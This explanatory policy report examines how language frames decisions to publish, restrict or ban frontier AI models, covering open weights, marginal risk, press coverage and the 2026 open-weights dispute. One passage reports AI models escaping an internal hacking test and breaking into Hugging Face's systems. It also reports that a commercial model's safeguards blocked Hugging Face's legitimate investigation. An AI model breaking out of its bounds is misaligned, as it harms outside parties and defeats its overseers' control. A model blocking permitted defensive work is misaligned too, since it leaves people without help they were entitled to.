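# How framing shapes which decisions to release, restrict or ban frontier AI seem possible

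## What is decided about frontier AI, and how language could bear on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some critics dispute the word "frontier" because it likens building software to settling new land. The companies that build these systems, and the governments with authority over those companies, decide who may use each system and on what terms, and sometimes whether anyone should build the next one. Framing means presenting an issue so that one account of the problem, its cause and its remedy stands out. Researchers have studied framing in disputes over war, public health and pollution. Many of them hold that it influences decisions before anyone weighs the advantages and disadvantages, because it affects which options people regard as realistic.

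### The decisions

Training a large model produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, and with some skill can alter it. A developer can keep the file and let others send requests to the model over the internet (controlled access), or publish the file (open weights). Most disputes about "release" concern this choice, but there are other options.

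| Decision | Who can take it | Who can undo it, and how far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer can release the model later. Code or successor models that staff made with it remain. |
| Access for approved users | The developer, sometimes on terms agreed with a government | The developer can close an account. What the user learned or made remains. |
| Public access through the developer | The developer | The developer can restrict, change or shut the service. |
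| Open weights | The developer, or whoever leaks or steals the file | Nobody, once other people hold copies. |
| Withdrawal after release | The developer, or a court or regulator with power to order it | The developer can restore a hosted service. With open weights, withdrawal removes only the developer's own download page. |
| A halt to training | One developer for its own models; a government, or several developers by agreement, for more | Work can resume from a saved state. Time lost to a rival does not come back. |
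| A legal ban | A legislature, an agency with delegated power, or several states by treaty | The legislature can repeal it. Skills and firms that have moved abroad may not return. |

Developers also combine these options. In a staged release, the developer gives access to more users in steps, with time between them to watch for harm or let others prepare defences. The developer can reverse the release until it releases the weights.

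*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains the technical difference between hosted models and published weights. The provider of a hosted model can monitor requests, limit their rate, and identify and block users at any time. Nobody can reliably monitor a model on someone else's machine, and its holder can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) without restriction. The paper also lists drawbacks of the provider's control for users. A hosted model can change without notice, and people who send it sensitive data have to worry about surveillance, whereas someone with a local copy can keep the same version for as long as they like. Speakers can therefore frame the same control as the developer's power to intervene or as the user's dependence on the developer.

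Each row of the table describes a decision by a particular body. A company can stop training its own models tomorrow, but it cannot decide that nobody will train such models, and a national parliament can decide that only for firms under its jurisdiction. People arguing about whether "we" can stop something often switch between these two decisions without noticing, even though the answer depends heavily on who "we" are.

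### Options that people treat as feasible

People who make such decisions rarely consider everything in the table. They choose among the feasible options, which are the decisions that participants treat as realistic, whether or not they are right to. This report examines the claim that language helps determine which options are treated as feasible. The political scientist Carol Bacchi makes a strong version of this claim in *Problematizations in health policy* (2016). She argues that the way a policy represents a problem limits what people talk about as possible or desirable, and also what they talk about as impossible. In environmental politics, early studies of disputes over nuclear power and acid rain examined "the shared imagination of feasible and unfeasible policies", as Leipold, Feindt and colleagues recount in *Discourse analysis of environmental policy revisited*.

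The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives an example of how framing can exclude an option, taken from the American debate before the Gulf War. Elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so news coverage contained only two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Reporters covered the contest between those two in detail but did not count proposals to negotiate as news. Without publicity, negotiation won few supporters, so elites faced no pressure to widen the debate, even though nobody had refuted the case for negotiating.

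The mechanism is plausible, but the example also shows how hard it is to isolate the role of language. The elites had their own reasons for not wanting negotiation, and Entman calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", which implies that power produces the frame. The elites' interests could explain the whole episode, with the vocabulary merely reflecting them. The example does support the more modest claim that once a range of options becomes part of how people commonly talk, it can persist without anyone having to defend it.

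Some options are impossible however they are described. For example, a developer cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Other options fail for lack of money or legal authority. Language is most likely to matter when an option looks impossible because everyone expects everyone else to refuse. People form those expectations largely from what others say, so talk could plausibly help make such an option feasible or keep it infeasible.

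### Frames, discourses, coalitions and imaginaries

Much of the vocabulary for studying how language bears on policy decisions belongs to the "argumentative turn" in policy analysis, Frank Fischer and John Forester's 1993 call to study public policy through the arguments people make about it. The concept of a frame is older and had been used inconsistently across several disciplines, and Entman wrote his article to clarify it. He defines framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them more salient in a text, meaning easier for an audience to notice and remember, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A single text need not do all four. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which reporters picked out civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels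 as atheistic aggressors and commended support for the other side.

Two invented sentences about the same model weights show how this applies to a release decision: "Publishing these weights would hand a weapon to terrorists" and "Withholding these weights would hand the technology to three companies." Each names a danger and a culprit and implies a remedy, and a reader could accept both as true.

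Entman locates frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, and these frames need not match. A reader with firm convictions may take from an article the opposite of what its writer intended, and a reader may miss an idea that the writer repeats ten times if it doesn't connect to anything they already know.

A discourse is larger than a frame. The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer defined it in 1995 as a collection of ideas, concepts and categories through which people give meaning to things, and which they keep alive through an identifiable set of practices. *Discourse, framing and narrative* (van Hulst, Metze and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition. Practices such as having every applicant fill in a form, or running the same test in every laboratory, can sustain a way of thinking as well as any speech can. In comparisons of method like the 2024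 paper's, discourse analysts look mainly at such shared structures, while analysts of framing look more at what particular people do with words in a particular exchange.

A discourse coalition, also Hajer's term, is a set of story lines, the people who repeat them and the practices through which they repeat them. A story line is a short account of an issue that can stand in for a long argument. Members of a coalition need not share interests or have met. A start-up that wants free models and a civil libertarian who distrusts large firms can both repeat that openness makes AI safer. Hajer studied the British acid rain controversy, and *Acid rain in Great Britain* (Hajer, 1995) describes how the government stubbornly denied that emissions from its coal-fired power stations damaged the environment abroad.

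The term sociotechnical imaginary comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology. It means a collectively held, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey draw on their own experience of AI policymaking in the United Kingdom and Canada and report that inevitability and hype were among the dominant themes. Their account is useful as testimony from two participants. To establish an imaginary, a researcher would also have to show that people well beyond the consultations hold the vision. Institutional backing is harder to show, and would require evidence of the vision in budgets, agencies and plans.

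### How a discourse study proceeds

The researcher chooses a body of texts, marks passages with short labels (codes), groups the codes into larger patterns and draws conclusions from them. Van Hulst and colleagues demonstrate this on only four pages of transcript from the British inquiry into the Iraq War, in which Sir Roderic Lyne, a member of the inquiry, questions the former prime minister Tony Blair in January 2010.

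In those pages, policy towards Saddam Hussein is repeatedly called "containment", and the worry is that he was "breaking out". Van Hulst and colleagues group both expressions under one metaphor, a dangerous creature in an enclosure. In their comparison of the speakers, Lyne summarises the sanctions as largely effective. Blair appears to agree, but describes the sanctions as eroding and makes the attacks of 11 September 2001 the turning point in a "calculus of risk", although Lyne had mentioned the date only to divide the discussion into periods. The researchers add that a fuller study would compare these accounts with others, such as those of protesters who saw the war as being about oil.

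Anyone can check that the words recur, but reading them as describing a caged creature is an interpretation. A sceptic could reply that "containment" had been ordinary foreign-policy jargon since the Cold War, so neither man need have pictured a cage. The transcript also dates from 2010, years after the invasion, so it is good evidence of how Blair justified the policy then but much weaker evidence of how he thought about it in 2002.

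A study of frontier AI would apply the same steps to release announcements, consultation responses and hearings. Two coders might separately label sentences such as "the weights will leak anyway" and "someone else will publish it", compare their labels, and group both sentences under a heading like "control is futile". Relying on such texts is a weakness, because a company's announcement contains only the reasons it was willing to publish and leaves out options that somebody dropped in a meeting. Leipold and colleagues observe that discourse analysts typically rely on existing documents and seldom on interviews or observation, so this weakness is common.

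They also report a more basic complaint, that some political scientists left discourse analysis out of their handbooks because it did not follow scientific norms such as clarity and hypothesis-testing. Many discourse analysts would answer that no observer has the neutral standpoint this complaint assumes. That may be a fair defence of interpretation, but it does not help establish whether a frame changed a decision. This is a causal question, and anyone who claims that a frame changed a decision should be able to say what evidence would have led them to conclude that it didn't.

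### A worked example: licensing open-weight models

Bacchi's method needs fewer texts, since it can start from a single proposal. In Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*, the premise is that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. If an employer offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, the implied problem is that women lack training. Six questions follow, here in shortened form:

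1. What does the proposal take the problem to be?
2. What assumptions lie underneath?
3. How did this view of the problem come about?
4. What does it leave unquestioned, and could one think about the problem differently?
5. What effects does it have?
6. Where do people produce and defend it, and how could others challenge it?

Under the proposal to "license open-weight models above a capability threshold", a developer would need permission before publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set level on certain tests. On this view, the problem is the unlicensed publication of capable models, and the danger lies in the weights and arises when they are released. Someone who proposed spending the same effort on hospitals' computer security would worry about the same attacks but would see the problem as weak defences.

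The drafter of the licence must assume that testers can measure dangerous capability before release and that their result will still hold afterwards. The second assumption is especially shaky for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. The drafter also assumes that danger rises with capability, that a competent licensing office exists or could exist, and that this office can enforce its rules on publishers.

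Under the rule, a company needs no licence to train an equally capable model and sell access to it or use it only internally, so neither the training of such models nor the concentration of control over them comes up as a problem. The rule also ignores who can run which models. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end graphics processors, about $200,000 of hardware before the cost of servers, while small distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. A capability threshold might cover the large model but not the small ones, though far more people can use the small ones. A fixed threshold also takes no account of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

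The licensing scheme makes the publisher responsible. It does not cover the person who alters the model and attacks someone with it, though criminal law may still apply to them, or the cloud company that rents out the hardware. The developer has to apply for a license, and officials have to judge technical evidence. Independent researchers who relied on free weights have no role in the procedure unless someone adds one for them.

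The questions about origin and defence cannot be answered here, because a one-line proposal has no history. For an actual bill, the analyst would trace earlier drafts, what it borrowed from other licensing regimes, and the groups that argued for and against it.

A proposal can be poor evidence of what its supporter believes, because people often back a measure as the best they can get. A campaigner might think the problem is the training of frontier models but support a licence for open weights because no other bill has a chance. The proposal is still decent evidence of what the rule would treat as the problem once in force, which is probably enough for most uses of the method. Bacchi in any case says that she studies assumptions policymakers have not examined, rather than deliberate, strategic framing.

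The exercise also does not show that the licence is a bad idea. Bacchi rejects the view that any one truth is as good as another, and she does not deny that troubling conditions exist. She asks analysts to put the same questions to their own proposals, which the slides of Bacchi (2021) list as a seventh step. An analyst who concludes from the exercise that the state should license closed models as well still assumes that capability is the problem and that the state is the right judge of it.

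### Presence, persuasion and decision

Writers on framing often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a frame appears in a text, that it persuaded someone, and that it changed a decision.

Careful coding can show that a text contains a frame, but Entman is explicit that finding one "does not guarantee" any influence on what the audience thinks. In his example, a committed civil libertarian might reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster describes the issue purely in terms of public health. To show persuasion, a researcher has to compare people who were given different wordings, as survey experiments do.

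It is harder still to show that language changed a decision. *Analyzing transitions through the lens of discourse networks* (2021) follows the German struggle over coal from 2000 to 2020 through the archives of two daily newspapers. It identifies a stable coalition that used climate change as its main story line against coal, and concludes that the phase-out decision of 2020 "can be interpreted as the success of this coalition". The cautious wording is appropriate, because newspaper archives can show who said what and how steadily they said it, but cannot by themselves rule out other explanations. Cheaper alternatives or a bargain between parties might have brought the same decision even if the coalition had said nothing, or politicians might have decided first and used the story line afterwards to justify it.

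Influencing a decision about frontier AI may not require persuading the public. A handful of people inside a company can decide to publish a model's weights, so a frame that only they accept could determine the outcome even if public opinion doesn't change. Most of a country may also accept a frame that never reaches the people making the decision.

Framing has its most important effect on which options seem feasible when it keeps an option from coming up at all, and this effect is also the hardest to study. Nobody votes against the option or announces its rejection, so the public record looks the same whether nobody could imagine the option or people considered it and dropped it for good reasons. To tell these apart, a researcher needs evidence beyond public texts, such as an internal memo that lists the alternatives, or a comparable company or government that talked about the issue differently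 and did raise the option.

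## The case that open release is the normal course

During the 2010s AI researchers commonly published their models alongside their papers, even at large companies, as Google did with its language model BERT. From about 2020, as models grew larger and more capable, practice diverged, and OpenAI, for example, did not release the weights of GPT-3. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025) recounts this history. The earlier practice helps explain why many developers regard open release as the normal course and think a developer should publish a model unless somebody gives a good reason not to.

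A prominent recent statement of the position is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers that the chip maker and 24 other companies and organisations signed on 24 July. The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who published their code so that anyone could study and improve it, when many people believed software would advance only under tight company control. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories expect open weights to do something similar for AI. Start-ups and universities could build on a strong model without paying to train one. Customers could keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. Outsiders could examine the models and find faults, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that only its owner can detect.

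The signatories concede the main objection, that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar strength. They add that relying on only a few closed models would create single points of failure.

### Who has to prove what

A default determines what happens when the evidence is missing or mixed. While experts disagree about the danger, a developer may publish the weights if open release is the default, but must keep them private if the default is to withhold. The letter assumes a default of release when it warns against "premature restrictions" and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", because a restriction can be premature only if its supporters are expected to produce evidence first.

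There are decent reasons to put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict release. The harm from a needless restriction is hard to see, because it consists of companies never started and research never done. Approval also takes time. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the idea of a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, a complaint that applies to closed models too.

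But evidence of harm often appears only after release. A regulator can wait for that evidence with a hosted model, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. Open weights can't be recalled once released, so the evidence can only inform the decision about the next model.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defined the burden of proof more precisely in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define the marginal risk of publishing a foundation model, a large model that other people adapt to many tasks, as the misuse that the release adds beyond what is already possible with closed models and existing technology such as web search. Bommasani and other researchers had already used the idea in a Stanford policy brief of December 2023. *Open weights, open questions*, an article in the legal-technology trade publication ComplexDiscovery,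 credits that brief with shaping much of the later policy debate.

Suppose someone fears that an open model will help criminals write fraudulent emails. An analyst has to compare the model's emails with the ones criminals already write by hand or with a hosted model, and account for spam filters, because a convincing email alone doesn't show that the model adds risk. If the filters stop all of these emails equally well, the marginal risk is small. If a model could guide a novice through a laboratory step that can't be learned through a search engine, the marginal risk could be large, even if very few people ever tried it.

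The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied this reasoning in its July 2024 report on powerful models with widely available weights. It advised the government to monitor the evidence rather than restrict such models at that time. Open release thus remained the default, subject to what the monitoring found. ComplexDiscovery describes the Stanford researchers' position as compatible, reporting that they considered the evidence of added danger thin compared with the alarm in policy debate and warned against blanket restrictions.

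A release's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Once one developer has published a strong model, the next can truthfully argue that releasing an equally strong one adds almost no risk. Every release in a long series could pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk rose a great deal. A comparison of open and closed models can also mislead if it considers only their capabilities, because the provider of a closed model can still block a user.

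Open models have become far more capable since the NTIA reported. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. On that index, Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from April 2024, scores 121, a little below the original GPT-4. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model, would help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

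Evidence of actual harm has accumulated much more slowly, as ComplexDiscovery also notes. The 2024 finding is therefore out of date, but no measurement has yet shown that the marginal risk is now high. Governments have responded differently to this gap. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing before release and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those it classes as a systemic risk. It presumes that a model is a systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. So in Europe the presumption in favour of openness weakens as models become more capable.

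### How far the software comparison holds

If an open-source program leaks passwords, a competent programmer can often read the code and find the lines responsible. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, because they are billions of numbers and no single one makes the model give bad advice. Researchers with the weights can still do a good deal that users of a hosted model can't, such as studying the model's internal activity or checking how further training changes it. But they usually lack the material the developer used to make the model. Paris and colleagues found that six of the eight models newspapers most often call open come with very little information about their training data. The comparison with open-source software therefore gives more support to the claim that openness helps outsiders test a model than to the claim that they can understand it.

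The comparison with open-source software is weakest on repair. When someone finds a flaw in the software, the maintainers publish a corrected version, and most users want to install it because the flaw endangers them. Some never do, and their machines remain vulnerable, so a software release is not fully reversible either. A model's flaw, however, may be that it helps its user attack someone else. That user has no reason to install a safer version and can keep the old one indefinitely. A better software parallel might be the tools for breaking into computers that security researchers publish. Publishing these tools can improve security by showing defenders what to fix, but it works much less well where the fix takes years.

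Large open-weight models also cost more to run than most software, which costs almost nothing to copy and runs on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, the open-weight model behind the July letter, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Few people can run it at home, though many could rent a machine or pay a hosting company. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2023 that auditing the largest models can take more resources than any independent auditor has, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

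Licences can also limit the freedom that the word "open" suggests. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's custom licence permits use, modification and distribution but requires some companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with its developer. Established definitions of open-source software do not allow such restrictions.

An incident in July 2026 gave the argument about defenders a real example. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the models being tested escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial provider's model, but that model's safeguards blocked the work. It then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* recounts. A closed provider's safeguards can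 therefore obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency. Open weights aren't necessarily the only solution, since a provider could relax its safeguards for defenders it has approved beforehand. But those defenders would still need the provider's permission, whereas Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone.

### Whether openness spreads power

Widder, West and Whittaker also dispute the claim that openness spreads power, arguing that "open" AI can entrench the firms it is supposed to weaken. A large company that publishes a model may gain free improvements from outside developers and recruits who already know its tools. If enough people build on the model, the company sets the standard for everyone else. The journalist Michael Shepard (2026) points out that open models could also raise Nvidia's chip sales by spreading the use of AI, whatever happens to the price of models.

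Defenders of openness can reply that users depend less on the developer of a published model, since their own copies keep working even if the developer closes down. Rival companies can also host the same model and compete on price, if the licence lets them. The letter's signatories argue that this competition extends to chips, cloud computing and applications.

Both arguments are plausible because they concern different kinds of power. Publishing weights gives many people control over how they use a model but very little control over who can train the next one, because few organisations can afford the computing power needed. The signatories seem to recognise this, since they ask the government to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared training data. A policymaker who wants to spread power would probably need those measures as well as open weights,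 and could adopt those measures without settling how dangerous open weights are.

### How newspapers describe openness

If most people hear the debate as a choice between "open" and "closed", they may not think of intermediate arrangements such as staged release. To examine how the press presents the choice, Paris and colleagues searched six newspapers: *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, France's *Le Monde* and the English-language *China Daily*. They kept all 223 articles from January 2020 to March 2025 that had at least one sentence entirely about openness in AI, and one of the researchers read and coded them all.

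Only 16 of the articles appeared before June 2023. Coverage rose that summer, when Meta released Llama 2 and other companies opened up their own models, and it jumped after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. More than a third of the total, 79 articles, appeared in the next ten weeks. The largest group, 94 articles, is mainly about a particular company or model launch, while only 25 focus on security and safety.

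The terminology came almost entirely from software. Of 156 English-language articles, 146 used "open source" for an AI model or system and only four used "open weight" or "open weights". Source code appears in 35 of the 92 passages that define openness, weights in six and data in four. Some articles also used the terms incorrectly. *USA Today* described the DeepSeek app as completely open-source, though only the underlying model was open and the app was proprietary. *The New York Times* and *Le Monde* called the first version of Llama open source, although Meta had granted access to academics case by case and tried to have leaked copies taken down. *Le Monde* described GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as open in one article and closed in another.

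| What the articles mention | Articles out of 223 | Share of passages presented as opinion or as disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to society | 147 | 56% |
| Risks to society | 71 | 64% |
| Benefits to companies | 59 | 38% |

Benefits to society appeared in about twice as many articles as risks, though the imbalance varied by newspaper. *China Daily* was consistently favourable and was the only paper that never mentioned a debate between open and closed AI. Reporters were especially careful with the claim that openness improves security and safety, which they attributed to someone or presented as contested in 87% of the passages about it.

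Paris and colleagues mainly criticize coverage for treating openness as all or nothing. Very few articles mention degrees of openness or distinguish between kinds of AI, though publishing a system that makes fake pornography is obviously different from publishing one that sorts films by genre. They blame journalists only in part, because the executives, researchers and officials whom reporters quote often talk the same way. They recommend "open weights" for models released without training data or code, and "open source AI" only for models that include these or meet an agreed definition.

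The study is good evidence about the vocabulary in these newspapers. It is weaker evidence about their countries, because *China Daily* is a state-run paper for foreign readers and one paper cannot represent the French press. The keywords may also have favoured business stories about product launches. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that one-sided articles polarise opinion, but they did not test readers, so it is unknown whether these articles had that effect.

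### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

People often described the dispute of July 2026 as a quarrel between supporters and opponents of openness, even though more exact terms such as "open weights" were also in use. It began on 16 July, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington at a model that might rival the best American systems for far less money. On 22 July a White House official accused Moonshot of copying abilities from a model made by Anthropic, an American company that sells access to closed models. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot had already denied such accusations, and several AI researchers doubted that it had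 had enough time. The US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over distillation that amounts to theft.

The open letter appeared two days later and mentioned neither Moonshot nor China. Its first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French model developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google, which both mainly sell access to closed models, joined over the weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Amazon, which was not among the first signatories, but not Anthropic.

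The signatories resemble what Hajer calls a discourse coalition, because a chip maker, publishers of open models and sellers of closed ones all repeated the same account of how openness made American software great. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since the signatories asked the government not to restrict open models but didn't ask any company to publish one.

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also rejected forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models, an idea reportedly under discussion in Washington. He argued that such a ban would protect American AI firms from competition but would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely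 to be legitimate American businesses, or about a foreign army that trains its own model in secret.

He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers control, but not that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years.

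Both sides reject a ban on open weights, but they disagree about testing. Amodei presents tests as neutral, since whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". But a compulsory test shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who may not publish until the results are in. Amodei also thinks guardrails are very hard to apply to open models, so a uniform standard might let one company sell access to a model while stopping another from publishing the weights of an equally capable one. Someone who considers open release the normal course could reasonably call that a restriction, even though the standard applies to each model separately. Whether it would be justified depends on how well the tests predict harm.

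Much of the criticism of Anthropic concerned its motives. Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, suggested that it was holding back because open models compete with its business. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* called the company inconsistent because it had argued in June, after a US order led it to switch off two of its own models, that the same capability was widely available elsewhere. The article also gives the obvious reply, that selling access to a model one still controls differs from publishing it. Commercial interest doesn't show which position is right, since Nvidia, Meta and Mistral stand to gain from openness and Anthropic may gain from limits on it.

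### What a lag of a few months means for restrictions

How much a restriction could achieve depends partly on how soon an open model matches the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, before Kimi K3. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They then averaged the gaps. This method favors open models, because it counts one as caught up when there is at least a 5% chance that it is really the better model. When the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

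Other estimates vary with the model and the task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. After Kimi K3's launch, the newsletter Interconnects estimated an overall gap of three to five months, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to how far open models trail in any one dangerous skill.

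The figures count against a ban that binds only American developers. Chinese companies published the leading open models of early 2026, and attackers could still download them. The ban would remove American alternatives and might leave the most dangerous open model available. A rule that also bound Chinese developers could achieve much more, because it could keep later, stronger models under their developers' control for as long as those developers complied. The image of a genie out of its bottle fits Kimi K3 because its weights are already published, but not models that haven't been trained yet.

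Even a few months can be useful if defenders get the strongest models first. Software companies might find and fix many of the worst flaws in their products before an open model with the same hacking ability appears. In biology, four months would hardly matter if Amodei is right about the pace of defence. He also contends that distillation and smuggled chips help Chinese developers keep up. If so, policies against both would lengthen the lag, though nobody has measured by how much.

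A short lag also weakens the case against waiting. If users of open models are already about four months behind, they would lose some capability and some money if the weights were published a few months later, after tests or repairs, but they would still have open models. Anyone who regards open release as normal could accept such a delay and still expect the weights to come out.

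## The case for limiting access to dangerous models

Supporters of limited access ask largely for a delay of a few months, which some supporters of open release could accept. They believe that some capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, and that developers should release models with those capabilities in stages, starting with trusted users, to give defenders a head start. Few of them expect a dangerous capability to stay scarce for long. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to give defenders time before rivals caught up. The company's Logan Graham expected rivals to release similarly powerful models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

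Limiting access is appealing partly because one company can do it without waiting for a law or a treaty. If the company turns out to have been too cautious, it can give more people access.

### What the position borrows from software and biology

Security researchers have long followed a procedure called coordinated or responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits for a patch before publishing the details. Biologists who work on dangerous viruses tend to be more secretive, because instructions for making a virus can help an attacker even if nobody knows how to make a vaccine.

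Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and would be able to use it. Publication is most helpful to people with enough skill to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. The form of publication also matters, because finished code especially helps people with less skill, and trained weights especially help people who could not afford to train the model.

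How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they would learn anything new, how many more people would start working on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software does well on the last two, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He was following the habits of a field where fixes are easy to distribute, but the only complete remedy for this flaw was to give up master keys, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

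Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI researchers were making the same mistake. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Automatic detection is only a partial defence. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the benefits to science and the economy, which could still justify publishing.

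They also reject the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Marginal risk is a weak test because it lets a developer justify each release by pointing to the previous one, and this rule would prevent that. But a developer cannot decide for its rivals. If they are certain to publish, holding back deprives users of some benefit and gives defenders little, so the rule makes most sense as a norm that others might be persuaded to adopt.

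When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, the main worry was fake text. By 2026 it was often hacking, where the software comparison fits much better because programmers can patch the flaws a model finds. Defence is much slower in biology, so anyone who wants to limit access there probably has to justify a restriction with no obvious end date.

### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI published a much smaller version, with code for generating text from it and a technical paper. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce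 abuse, spam and phishing messages.

In its announcement, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would at first limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to return to the subject in six months but did not lay out any further stages.

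OpenAI announced a staged release in an update in May. It published a second version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger ones to partners working on security and on preparing society for such models. It published the 345-million version partly because, it said, many others could already train something similar. It also released about 250,000 text samples from each model so that researchers could work on detection. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that OpenAI released the full model in November, the last of four sizes released over nine months.

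The press summarized OpenAI's position on GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that appears in neither the February post nor the May update. Fortune later applied it to Mythos Preview in the headline of *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026), an article that also mentions GPT-2. OpenAI had described a provisional decision about timing, but the phrase makes the danger sound like a fixed property of the model, which should still be present in November. Anyone who remembered only the phrase would naturally take the full release as an admission that OpenAI had exaggerated, although a staged release is supposed to end in full release. The absence of a disaster afterwards does not show whether OpenAI exaggerated, since it is consistent with both a harmless model and a useful delay.

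Critics had objected long before November. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before making them public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he argued that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness. He favoured publishing both times, which may be a sign of how strong the default of publishing was.

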